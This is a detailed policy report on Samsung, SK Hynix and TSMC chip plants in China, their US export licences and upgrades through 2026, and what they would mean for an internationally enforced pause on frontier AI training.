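# Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC Chip Plants in China and What They Mean for an Enforced AI Pause

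## The four plants and what they make

Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, both South Korean, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) own four large chip factories in mainland China. Samsung makes flash memory, the kind that stores files, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes working memory for computers in Wuxi, west of Shanghai, and flash memory in the northern port of Dalian, in a factory it bought from Intel. TSMC makes older generations of computing chips in Nanjing. All four plants depend on American, Japanese and Dutch machines. In 2025 the US government replaced the plants' standing permission to receive American machines with annual licences.

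The plants matter to the idea of an enforced AI pause, which is a halt or cap on training frontier AI systems that its backers would verify and, if necessary, impose on states that had not agreed to it. The states best placed to impose one are those whose firms supply advanced chips and chipmaking tools, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands (hereafter "the coalition"). China is the state on which the coalition would most likely have to impose a pause, and all four plants are in China but owned by firms from coalition states.

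### What a fab does

A chip factory, or fab, starts with thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines lay a film of material on the wafer, print a pattern on the film with light, and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat the cycle, often hundreds of times, until the wafer carries hundreds of finished chips. *The chip landscape*, an OECD survey of the world's fabs, calls this the most capital-intensive step in the industry. Chipmakers state the size of a fab in wafers per month. That number doesn't reflect how many chips fit on a wafer or how many of them work, so it is a poor way to compare fabs that make different things. All four plants here use 12-inch wafers.

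Logic chips, such as phone processors and the accelerators that train AI models, do computation. DRAM is fast working memory that holds the data a processor is using and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower but keeps its contents without power, so it is used for storage in phones, laptops and data-centre drives. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which every leading AI chip needs, is a stack of vertically connected DRAM chips that sits right beside an AI processor. The processor can read from it far faster than from ordinary memory elsewhere on the circuit board.

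Fabs specialise heavily. Of the 79 fabs in the OECD data that can make DRAM or NAND, more than 88% make no other type of chip, and 96% of the 48 advanced logic fabs make only advanced logic. Whoever controls a NAND plant would have to replace much of its equipment to make AI processors there.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Logic makers name each node by a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), and a smaller number means a newer process that packs in more transistors. Below about 16 nm, the number no longer simply tracks the size of the chip's features and is partly a marketing choice. DRAM makers use letters instead: 1z is the third generation of their 10-nanometre class and 1a is the fourth (SemiWiki, 2026, a translated article from the Korean trade paper ETNews). NAND makers stack memory cells and identify each generation by its number of layers. A 236-layer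 chip stores more in the same area than a 128-layer one.

Lithography, the printing step, limits how small a chip's features can be. The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines shine 193 nm light through a film of water to sharpen the image. Fabs need this immersion technique from about the 40 nm node down, and engineers have extended it to much smaller nodes by printing a single layer in several passes. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light and can print the finest patterns in one pass. Fabs need them at 5 nm and below, the nodes used for today's leading AI processors. Export restrictions keep EUV machines out of all fabs in China, including foreign-owned ones. This affects DRAM plants more than NAND plants, because NAND makers gain capacity mostly by stacking cells, which depends more on deep, precise etching than on finer printing.

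### Samsung in Xi'an

Samsung signed an agreement with Shaanxi province in April 2012, broke ground that September and began full production in May 2014. *Samsung chip facility opens in Xi'an* (Lu and Ma, 2014) put the first phase at $7 billion and called it the largest single foreign-invested project in China up to then. By December 2019, according to Business Recorder's *Samsung to invest an extra $8 billion in China chip plant*, Samsung had added commitments of $7 billion and then $8 billion to an initial $10.8 billion, for a total of nearly $26 billion.

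Published estimates of the site's output differ. SemiMedia (2022) reported that the second fab was running at its full capacity of 130,000 wafers a month, on top of 120,000 at the first, for a total of 250,000. Four years later, *Samsung Xi’an NAND Output Reportedly Dips 5%–6% Amid 200+ Layer Shift* (2026), from the market-research firm TrendForce, whose news service relays the Korean business press, put the site's output at about 150,000 a month before upgrade work cut it by 5–6%. The later figure is the better guide to current output. The 2022 figure may be the plant's capacity, while the later one may reflect how much Samsung chose to produce after a slump in memory prices.

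By April 2026 Samsung had begun mass production of 236-layer NAND at Xi'an in place of the old 128-layer product, and it is preparing a 286-layer line. The plant makes about 40% of Samsung's NAND according to most press accounts, including Kwon's *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (2026), a Korean summary of Reuters reporting. TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026) gives a little lower estimate, 30–35% of output in 2025. Samsung's Chinese chip subsidiary made a net profit of 1.11 trillion won that year on revenue of 8.64 trillion.

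Samsung does not publish a customer list for the plant, but it told Reuters that it is upgrading the plant to meet growing demand from customers worldwide, including Americans. It held 33.5% of the Chinese NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, behind the domestic chipmaker YMTC at 38.5%.

### SK Hynix in Wuxi

Wuxi is the oldest of the four. SK Hynix agreed to build there in 2004 and started making DRAM in 2006, according to China Daily's *SK Hynix's expanded fab plant in Wuxi complete*. Newer processes required more steps and larger machines, so the company ran short of cleanroom, the filtered space where wafers must stay during processing. In April 2019 it opened a second building of similar size, 316 metres long, as part of an $8.6 billion expansion. SK Hynix has spent tens of trillions of won at Wuxi since 2006, according to SemiWiki's article (ten trillion won is roughly $7 billion).

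In January 2026 the Wuxi plant could process 180,000 to 190,000 wafers a month, about 90% of them on the 1a process. SK Hynix had announced the move from 1z to 1a two years earlier. Its version of 1a needs EUV, so the company does the EUV step in Korea and the rest in Wuxi. The move to 1a lets Wuxi make DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers. SK Hynix makes its most advanced DRAM in Korea and uses Wuxi for general-purpose products.

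Wuxi still makes a large share of SK Hynix's DRAM, though that share has been falling. It was about half in 2019, CDRinfo reported at the time, and TrendForce estimates 35–40% for 2025. In June 2026, TrendForce put Wuxi's output at about 200,000 wafers a month out of a company total of 550,000, or 36%. SK Hynix wants to reach a million a month by 2030, mostly by building in Korea. If it does and Wuxi's output stays the same, the plant's share will fall to a fifth.

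SK Hynix relied heavily on Chinese customers when it decided on the second building. China brought in 15.8 trillion won in 2018, nearly 40% of the company's revenue, and the telecoms firm Huawei was a major buyer, according to SemiMedia. The AI boom has since shifted the company's sales towards data centres elsewhere, so the 2018 share helps explain why the plant grew but doesn't reflect current sales.

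### SK Hynix in Dalian

Intel opened the Dalian plant in 2010 and later converted it to NAND. In 2020 SK Hynix agreed to buy the factory and Intel's solid-state drive business, which makes storage drives from flash memory, for $9 billion. It took control shortly before the United States imposed broad controls on chipmaking equipment in 2022 (AsiaOne, *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*, 2026). The drive business became Solidigm, a California-based subsidiary with American staff that gets all its NAND from Dalian.

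China's competition regulator had to approve the sale and attached conditions. SK Hynix must sustain output of two types of solid-state drive for data centres. According to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Advances Xi’an to 236-Layer NAND; SK hynix Eyes Dalian Upgrade* (2026), the conditions still shape what the company decides to make there. They give Beijing formal influence over the plant's output, separate from any informal pressure it can put on factories in its territory.

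Dalian can process 100,000 wafers a month. SK Hynix began a second building there in May 2022, stopped when memory prices fell, and has now finished the shell. The building would add 50,000 wafers a month from 2027 if its chipmaking tools arrive (TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Restarts Dalian Fab 2, Targets 1H27 Mass Production* (2026)). As of November 2026, the US Commerce Department had not approved the tools.

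Sources differ on Dalian's technology. Kwon and the TrendForce item on the Dalian upgrade both give 192 layers, while the item on the second building describes production of mostly around 100 layers, using a cell design from when Intel owned the plant. The plant may well run more than one generation, with 192 layers probably the top of its range. Both figures are well below the 321 layers of SK Hynix's best Korean product. TrendForce puts Dalian's share of the company's NAND output at 40–45% in 2025, and at 35–40% in its August 2026 estimate.

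The Xi'an and Dalian plants together make an estimated 15% to 20% of the world's NAND. The figure comes from multiplying the ranges above by each company's share of global NAND revenue in the first quarter of 2026, which was 31.6% for Samsung and 17.6% for SK Hynix. It assumes that Chinese output sells for the same price as the rest, which overstates the value of Dalian's older chips.

### TSMC in Nanjing

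TSMC is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips that other companies design. TSMC (2016) announced a $3 billion investment in a wholly owned fab in Nanjing, with a planned capacity of 20,000 wafers a month at 16 nm. Production began in 2018. The company later added a line for 28 nm, an older process, and aimed for 40,000 wafers a month there by mid-2023 (Pan, *TSMC says Nanjing wafer fab expansion plans on track*). In April 2021, the board had set aside a further $2.9 billion for "mature technology capacity" (TSMC (2021)). The resolution did not name a site, but the timing and the technology fit Nanjing.

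Both lines now run at their planned size, 20,000 wafers a month at 16 and 12 nm and 40,000 at 28 and 22 nm, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2025 Overseas Split* (2026). They make automotive chips, power-management chips and microcontrollers (the small processors inside appliances and machinery). Nanjing's processes are far behind those used for leading AI accelerators; the 16 nm process first went on sale more than a decade ago.

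The Nanjing plant is small for TSMC. Taiwan's economics ministry put it at roughly 3% of the company's capacity (Hawkins and Lee, 2025, *U.S. pulls TSMC’s waiver for China shipments of chip supplies*). That number may be a little out of date, since 60,000 wafers a month is about 4% of the 17 million a year in TSMC's 2025 annual report. Nanjing brought in only 2.4% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, but it is very profitable. TSMC's accounts for 2025 show that the plant made a net profit of NT$27.6 billion on revenue of NT$70.8 billion, a margin of 39%, partly because the company has already written off most of the cost of its machines.

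| | Xi'an | Wuxi | Dalian | Nanjing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Samsung | SK Hynix | SK Hynix (Solidigm) | TSMC |
| Product | NAND | DRAM | NAND | Logic |
| Opened | 2014 | 2006 | 2010, by Intel | 2018 |
| Money invested | About $26bn committed by 2019 | Tens of trillions of won, 2006–2026 | $9bn purchase agreed in 2020, including the drives business | $3bn agreed in 2016, before the 28 nm line |
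| Wafers a month (2026) | About 150,000 | 180,000–200,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Technology (2026) | 236 layers | Mostly 1a | Up to 192 layers | 16/12 nm and 28/22 nm |
| Share of owner's output | 30–40% of NAND (2025–26) | 30–40% of DRAM (2025–26) | 35–45% of NAND (2025–26) | About 3% of capacity (2025) |

The three foreign-owned memory plants hold around two fifths of China's DRAM and NAND capacity. Together they can process about 435,000 12-inch wafers a month. The OECD counts capacity in 8-inch equivalents, and a 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so this comes to about 980,000 of the 2.37 million wafers a month that China could process in September 2025. The true share could be lower, since the OECD suspects that its data undercount Chinese fabs, or nearer half if Xi'an can still run the 250,000 wafers a month reported in 2022.

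### Why the firms built in China, and why the plants stay there

The first reason the companies gave for building in China was to be near customers. Samsung (2014) pointed out that electronics makers with factories in China accounted for about half of the world NAND market. TSMC already had more than 100 Chinese customers in 2016 and wanted to support them locally. Samsung also cited Xi'an's supply of engineers from more than 100 universities and research institutes.

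Subsidies certainly played a part, but it is hard to establish how large. Shaanxi's governor promised continuing support at the Xi'an opening, and Samsung's announcement didn't give its value. The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* estimated that 21 large chip firms received more than $50 billion in government support between 2014 and 2018, and found that all of them received investment incentives or help with research. These plants therefore very likely received some support, but the paper doesn't give a figure for any of them.

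Cost is the weakest of the usual explanations. Of the $8.6 billion for the Wuxi expansion, $1.6 billion was for the cleanroom and its supporting facilities. Most of the other $7 billion presumably went on machines, which cost about the same anywhere. Cheaper construction and labour help a little.

Even if most of a fab's value is in its machines, moving a whole production line out of China would be harder than moving single machines, because the owner needs an empty cleanroom to put it in. In 2025 SK Hynix sent equipment from Korea to its Chinese plants and brought ageing tools back, but it has little cleanroom space to spare for a whole line. The unfinished second building in Dalian was in effect the only place where it could add NAND capacity in 2026, and the first cleanroom at its next Korean NAND fab opens at the end of 2028.

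Engineers must then recalibrate each step and bring the share of good chips back up. Even an upgrade inside an existing building takes at least six months and can take more than a year, and the conversion at Wuxi took two years. Local staff hold much of the knowledge this work requires. *Internal Value Chains Remain Dependent on China Even as Multinationals Shift Production* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that process know-how and talent keep Asian manufacturers in China even as they open factories in America. Its case studies are a server maker, a chemicals firm and a cable company, so it supports the point about fabs only by analogy. Korean chipmakers also considered leaving unfeasible in 2023, when American subsidy rules raised the prospect of withdrawal, because they could lose more than 50 trillion won of investment, according to The Asia Business Daily's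 *Recurring China Risks*.

The plants remain in China, under divided control. Their owners answer to governments in Seoul and Taipei, both inside the coalition, but the land and most of the workers are Chinese. Many of the machines come from Applied Materials and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands, and the plants can't keep running without a steady supply of imports such as spare parts and chemicals. If the coalition tried to enforce a pause on China, the plants might give China chips and skills that the pause was meant to deny it. Beijing might also seize the plants or put pressure on them to make Seoul and Taipei back down. Or the coalition might use them to bargain with China, by offering to keep them supplied or threatening to let them shut down.

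## How American tools reach the plants: from standing permission to annual licence

Samsung needs US permission to bring in many of the machines, spare parts and software that its Xi'an factory uses, though not to run the factory itself. US export law applies to these goods wherever they go and whoever owns them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, can require a licence when an American company ships an etching machine to China, when a dealer in a third country sends the same machine on to China, or when one firm inside China passes it to another.

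The same rules cover goods made outside the United States if controlled American parts make up enough of their value, or if the maker used certain American technology or software to produce them (this second test is called the foreign direct product rule). Washington has mostly left Japanese and Dutch machines to those countries' own export authorities, though a bill now before Congress would press them to be stricter.

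Since October 2022, the rules have also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even when the goods involved aren't American. Within days, US toolmakers pulled their engineers out of the Chinese flash-memory maker YMTC. A plant in China may therefore need American approval to receive a machine, and further approval to get parts for it or a visit from the maker's engineers.

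### The October 2022 controls and the first waivers

On 7 October 2022, BIS announced the controls that covered these plants. They applied to fabs in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, DRAM at 18 nm and below, or NAND with 128 layers or more. A supplier who knew that its goods would go to such a fab needed a licence. Because the requirement depended on the fab as well as the item, even old tools and ordinary parts could need one.

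The foreign-owned plants fell within the restrictions, some only just. The Xi'an plant's main product had exactly 128 layers, and TSMC's more advanced production line in Nanjing ran at 16 nm. The Wuxi plant was already making DRAM on processes finer than 18 nm.

BIS said it would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs and decide case by case for fabs owned by multinationals. But even a favourable review takes time, and a fab runs day and night on imported parts. BIS therefore gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC one-year waivers that let American suppliers keep shipping to their Chinese plants.

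A year is a short time in chipmaking, and converting Wuxi to its present process took two years. In 2023 the South China Morning Post, citing TrendForce, reported that SK Hynix had dropped a plan to move Wuxi from its 1y process to the newer 1z and would expand its old 21 nm lines instead. Either SK Hynix changed course again or the report overstated the change, because by early 2024 the company was planning to move Wuxi from 1z to the still newer 1a. In the meantime, the US government had replaced the temporary waivers with a permission that had no end date.

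### Validated end-user status

BIS created the validated end-user (VEU) programme in 2007 so that officials could vet a customer once instead of vetting each shipment. A committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, and other agencies where appropriate, approves a company to receive specified goods at specified sites. Its suppliers can then ship those goods without a licence. In return, the company keeps records, reports to BIS and accepts reviews by US officials, on site if they ask.

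The Korean plants were already in the programme, but their older approvals were too narrow to solve the problem the 2022 controls had created. In October 2023 BIS widened the approvals for Samsung's plant and SK Hynix's Wuxi plant to cover everything under US export rules except certain EUV equipment, according to *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Dalian, still listed under Intel's name, had approval for a narrower range of goods. TSMC also received VEU status for Nanjing, but the US government never published it.

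Plants with the wide approval could therefore get American tools with almost no restrictions. Samsung could order an American etching machine for Xi'an to replace a broken one, to add a production line or to make chips with more layers, and US export law treated all three orders alike. The only technical limit was on EUV, which matters little for NAND.

### The revocation of August 2025

BIS announced on 29 August 2025 that it was ending the arrangement. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), appeared in the Federal Register on 2 September and took effect on 31 December. It removed three companies from the VEU list: Samsung China Semiconductor, SK hynix Semiconductor (China), and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), which SK Hynix had bought. TSMC's Nanjing plant wasn't on the published list,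 and the US government told TSMC separately that its status would also end on 31 December.

BIS issued the change as a final rule, without advance notice or public comment, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows. BIS could loosen or tighten the arrangement again just as quickly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). It called VEU status a "Biden-era loophole" that put American companies at a disadvantage, since no US-owned fab in China had the same privilege. That comparison is a bit odd, because Intel had sold its Dalian fab and no American firm still had a memory fab of this kind in China. The complaint makes more sense if BIS had in mind Micron, the American memory maker, which competes with both Korean firms from plants outside China.

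The companies had 120 days from publication to apply for and obtain licences. In the same press release, BIS said it intended to grant the licences they needed to operate their existing fabs, but not licences "to expand capacity or upgrade technology".

That sentence has shaped nearly all later discussion of the plants, but it is a statement of intent that BIS published outside the rule. The rule itself removes the three names and does not mention upgrades. BIS can depart from its stated intent in any single case without amending a regulation or telling the public.

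BIS estimated that the revocation would bring 1,000 more licence applications a year and put the total burden at 495 hours. That is about half an hour per application, which can only cover filling in the form. ArentFox Schiff noted that the estimate left out TSMC, and doubted that an agency already slow with licences could process all the applications in time to avoid disruption.

### The annual licences for 2026

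Washington eventually granted annual licences instead of making every supplier apply. In September 2025 US officials had suggested to Seoul that each company could declare its needs for the year in advance and receive approval for set quantities of equipment, parts and materials, and the 2026 licences followed that model. On 30 December, one day before VEU status lapsed, news broke that Samsung and SK Hynix had licences to bring chipmaking equipment into their Chinese plants during 2026 (LexisNexis' *U.S. approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, carrying the Reuters story).

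TSMC confirmed its own licence two days later. *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China* (Jin and Lee, 2025) quotes the company as saying that the licence let suppliers send US-controlled items to Nanjing "without the need for individual vendor licenses". TSMC also said the licence ensured uninterrupted operations and deliveries. For day-to-day running, an annual licence is therefore much closer to VEU status than to the ordinary system.

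| | Ordinary licence | VEU status, as widened in 2023 | Annual licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs approval | Each supplier | The plant, once | The plant, every year |
| Quantity | Fixed in each licence | No yearly limit | Fixed for the year |
| End date | Yes | None | End of the year |
| Newer technology | BIS decides case by case | Allowed, except certain EUV tools | Against BIS's stated policy, but at least partly allowed |

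Under the annual system, Washington can stop supplies to a plant by letting the permission expire. Under VEU status, it had to make a public decision to cut the plant off, and in 2025 it gave four months' warning. Because the annual approvals specify quantities, Washington could also allow fewer machines or leave out one type of tool without affecting the rest.

BIS should also learn a good deal about each plant from the yearly application, since a company that asks for a certain number of etching machines and spare parts has to say roughly what it will do with them. Under VEU status, BIS could review a company's records after the fact, but the company didn't need BIS to approve the list of equipment and parts beforehand.

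### The upgrades at Xi'an and Dalian

The technology in these plants has kept advancing since the start of 2026, which BIS's stated policy, if followed, would have prevented. The Xi'an plant has already gone from 128 layers to 236, and both Korean companies are planning further upgrades.

Spending had risen before the standing permission ended. Samsung and SK Hynix together invested 1.5 trillion won, about $1 billion, in their Chinese plants in 2025 to improve processes and capacity, according to TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix accelerate expansion in China* (2026). SK Hynix accounted for more than 1 trillion won of that. Its spending rose 102% at Wuxi and 52% at Dalian, according to company accounts cited in Ma's *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Some of this may have been a rush to bring in tools while no licence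 was needed, although a memory shortage gave both firms reason enough to invest.

In August 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) described both companies as raising equipment spending on their existing Chinese NAND lines through 2027, even as their future access to Western tools became harder to predict. In October, Reuters published the most detailed account so far of the companies' plans, citing four people who knew of them. Samsung is converting Xi'an to its ninth-generation, 286-layer NAND under a project internally called Monami. Kwon relays that it aims to make 5,000 wafers a month by December 2026 and 40,000 by December 2027. TrendForce estimates the whole site's output at about 150,000 wafers a month, so those targets are about 3% and a little over a quarter of the total.

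An earlier Chinese article, 赵's *三星、SK海力士加码中国NAND产能，西安、大连工厂投资明年前陆续落地*, gives a similar scale, drawing on the trade outlet ZDNet. It reports that Samsung began the conversion on one of Xi'an's two lines in the first half of 2026 and expects it to reach 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. Samsung also plans a further round of investment, chiefly in etching machines. It expected to settle the orders by the end of 2026 and make the investment in the second half of 2027.

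SK Hynix wants to move its Dalian plant from 192-layer chips to chips with 240 or more layers. Reuters reports that the company has approval to make chips of up to 240 layers there. It may also ask Washington for permission to research chips with more than 300 layers at the plant. According to *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片*, a Chinese summary of the Reuters report by 箫雨 (2026), that research would help prepare for possible production in the United States.

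Samsung and SK Hynix confirmed to Reuters that upgrades were under way and said they were working closely with Washington. Samsung added that its project complied with US export rules, and that it was neither expanding capacity nor building a new facility. Reuters couldn't establish how much of the necessary equipment the US government had approved. When Reuters asked BIS, the agency only referred to its 2025 statement, according to *三星和SK海力士推进中国工厂NAND升级，计划生产286层芯片* (2026), published by the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网).

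BIS hasn't withdrawn its policy against upgrades, yet two companies that depend on it for licences are openly upgrading. The simplest explanation is that BIS privately approved at least some of the upgrades. A 240-layer limit at a plant that makes 192-layer chips only makes sense as permission for newer technology. Some of the work may also use machines imported before the end of 2025 or machines from outside the United States. Earlier imports can't explain all of the work, because Samsung still has to order etching machines for 2027.

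SK Hynix has had less success with its second building at Dalian. The company asked for licences for extra American tools there and offered to build a plant in New York if it got them. On 4 December 2026 Washington still hadn't granted them, and SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm dropped the New York project (Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026)). This is hard to reconcile with 赵, who wrote in August that SK Hynix had begun spending on equipment for the second building in the third quarter, enough for about 30,000 wafers a month. SK Hynix may have spent the money on non-American machines, or on deposits and preparation. Either way, a production line can't make chips if even a few steps are missing, so the building probably can't open until the American tools arrive or SK Hynix finds substitutes.

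In practice, Washington seems to have tolerated newer technology inside existing buildings but held back tools for a new one. There are too few cases to call this a rule yet, and the Dalian request is still pending.

### What counts as an upgrade

BIS's policy depends on distinguishing maintenance, expansion and upgrading, but its press release defines none of them. Some cases are clear. A company maintains its plant when it replaces a worn-out pump with the same model. It expands the plant when it fills an empty building with machines to process more wafers, and upgrades it when it changes its machines and recipes so that the same building makes a newer generation of chip.

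These categories overlap for NAND, because each added layer puts more storage on the same wafer. When Xi'an moved from 128 layers to 236, each wafer gained about 84% more layers, while the plant's wafer output fell by only 5–6%. If storage per wafer rises in proportion to layers, which is only roughly true, a full conversion would increase the plant's storage output by about 74%. Samsung can still truthfully say that it hasn't expanded capacity, because the industry measures capacity in wafers rather than storage.

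Maintenance is also hard to distinguish from upgrading. Toolmakers stop selling old models, so a company replacing an ageing etching machine may only be able to buy one that cuts deeper holes, which makes it easier to add layers later. A licence that lists machines by type and number can't control how the plant uses them. A limit on the product, like the one at Dalian, works better because anyone can buy a drive, open it and count the layers in its chips.

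BIS hasn't said which year it measures expansion from. If Xi'an still has the machines behind the 250,000 wafers a month reported in 2022, Samsung could add about 100,000 a month to its present output by switching the idle ones back on. Whether that would be expansion depends on the baseline year.

People outside the companies and the US government have to guess at most of this, because US law keeps licence applications confidential. Neither the quantities for 2026 nor any list of tools is public. It is also unclear when SK Hynix obtained its 240-layer approval and whether Xi'an and Wuxi have their own ceilings. Samsung's target of 286 layers would exceed Dalian's limit, so any ceiling on Samsung must be higher.

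Samsung and SK Hynix have also begun to prepare for stricter US export controls. Both have been testing etching machines from AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker, for about two years, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026). A Chinese machine with no significant American content would not need an American licence, so an upgrade that used one could fall outside BIS's policy.

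### The MATCH Act

The licences cover goods from American suppliers. Exports of ASML's lithography machines and Tokyo Electron's etching machines depend mainly on Dutch and Japanese permission, and those governments have been more lenient than Washington, especially about older machines and servicing. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, aims to close that gap. It would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) from the Dutch technology news site IO+. Japanese toolmakers, including Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon, could also lose business.

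The bill exempts facilities that American or allied companies control, which would divide the Chinese chip industry by ownership. YMTC in Wuhan and Samsung in Xi'an both make NAND with more than 200 layers, and both rely on foreign machines. Under the bill, YMTC would lose new equipment and maintenance visits for its existing equipment, while Samsung could continue to receive both. BIS made a milder version of this distinction in 2022, when it adopted a presumption of denial for licences to Chinese-owned fabs and reviewed the others case by case. The bill would put the distinction into law and try to extend it to toolmakers in other countries.

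An exception from a new ban would not restore VEU status, however, so the four plants would presumably still need annual licences for American goods. The exception would also last only as long as the foreign owner kept control. If Beijing took over a plant, or Samsung sold Xi'an to a Chinese buyer, that plant would fall under the ban and lose its suppliers in several countries at once.

The bill could benefit Samsung and SK Hynix commercially. YMTC overtook Samsung in the Chinese NAND market in 2026, and a ban on tools and servicing would hurt YMTC while leaving the two Korean companies' plants in Xi'an and Dalian supplied. The Netherlands would get no similar benefit, and ASML has been earning about a fifth of its revenue in China. The Dutch government also insists on deciding for itself what Dutch companies may export.

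The bill's progress has been uneven. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures on China to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills (Political Wire (2026), *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, this was the last approval the three bills needed to join the defence package, though the main one is a ban on selling advanced Nvidia processors to China.

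That now looks less certain for the MATCH Act itself. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, has called it too broad and said it may be delayed to 2027 if Congress can't amend it in time (IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026)). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against it. Gallego still expects Congress to support further limits on chip technology for China, so a delay would more likely lead to a narrower bill than to no bill.

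### The licences for 2027

The 2026 licences expire at the end of December whatever Congress does. As of early December, neither BIS nor the companies appear to have announced replacements. The lack of an announcement isn't alarming in itself, since the 2026 licences only became public as the old permission was running out. BIS has said it intends to keep existing plants running, and nobody in Washington has publicly proposed shutting them. If the licences did lapse, each American supplier would have to apply separately for its own controlled shipments, and the plants would rely on their stocks of parts in the meantime.

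The terms for 2027 matter more than the date. Samsung plans to carry out almost all of its expansion from 5,000 to 40,000 wafers a month of 286-layer NAND that year, along with the installation of its extra etching machines. If BIS approves the American tools for that work, it will in practice have abandoned its policy against upgrades. If it does not approve them, the Xi'an plant can keep making 236-layer chips, but Samsung will have to delay most of the project or get the machines elsewhere.

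## What an enforced pause would ask of chip plants

Washington's decision on whether to renew the plants' licences for 2027 falls under ordinary export control. A pause on frontier AI training would add further rules, which so far exist only in researchers' proposals. These proposals deal mainly with data centres, where training takes place, but also cover chip factories because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and few factories can make them. Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

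Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments could watch for new fabs, inspect existing ones, restrict the equipment and materials that fabs need, or shut fabs down. They see no technical obstacle to a shutdown, and other states could confirm one from satellite images and electricity use. Inspections and equipment restrictions would still take significant work. One of their plans, a Chip Production Moratorium, would stop production of new AI computing hardware worldwide, and one state might impose it alone as a last resort.

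Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. By their count, three include fab inspections. Only two would control exports of chipmaking equipment, and the same two would cap chip production. One is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button". The other is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

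The draft treaty does not mention foreign-owned fabs in China, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their comparison. The claims below about the four plants are therefore inferences from rules for fabs in general.

### A pause that China joins

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would have the United States and China lead its member states. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a third of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a state that wanted to cheat would need many more chips hidden from inspectors.

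Article VI aims to keep such chips from existing. A technical body would track every new AI chip from the fabrication of its logic chips and HBM, through testing, packaging and assembly, to a monitored data centre. If it couldn't track AI chip production at a plant, that production would have to stop until it could. Washington and Beijing could also jointly cap the number of AI chips made each year at enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth.

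A cap matters even while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between the two countries, points out that computing power keeps growing while the frontier stands still. A state that later cheats in secret can then reach the frontier sooner, even though it starts no closer in capability.

The draft treaty requires each state to enforce the limits on training, chip clusters and research within its jurisdiction, whoever owns the facilities. It doesn't define jurisdiction, but on any ordinary reading a factory on Chinese soil falls under China's. China would have to let monitors into the four plants if the technical body chose to cover them, and would be responsible for violations there. South Korea would have no such duty for the Samsung and SK Hynix plants. It would also have no vote, at least at first, because the treaty's governing council, which decides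 by consensus, begins with only the United States and China.

The draft is less clear about which of the plants the technical body would monitor. Article VI applies to facilities "producing or potentially producing AI chips and relevant hardware" and leaves the definitions to an annex. Nanjing probably qualifies as a potential producer, since it makes logic chips and all its processes are 28 nm or finer, which the draft defines as advanced. Wuxi is borderline. It makes ordinary DRAM, but an inspector would want to confirm that none of its wafers went to a plant that stacks them into HBM. Xi'an and Dalian look exempt, since they make only NAND.

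The rules on chipmaking machines could still affect the NAND plants. AI chips could move between member states with a presumption of approval, but Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to each transfer of a chipmaking machine. Scher and colleagues are stricter about machines because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a state could join, use imported machines to build up a chip industry, and then withdraw.

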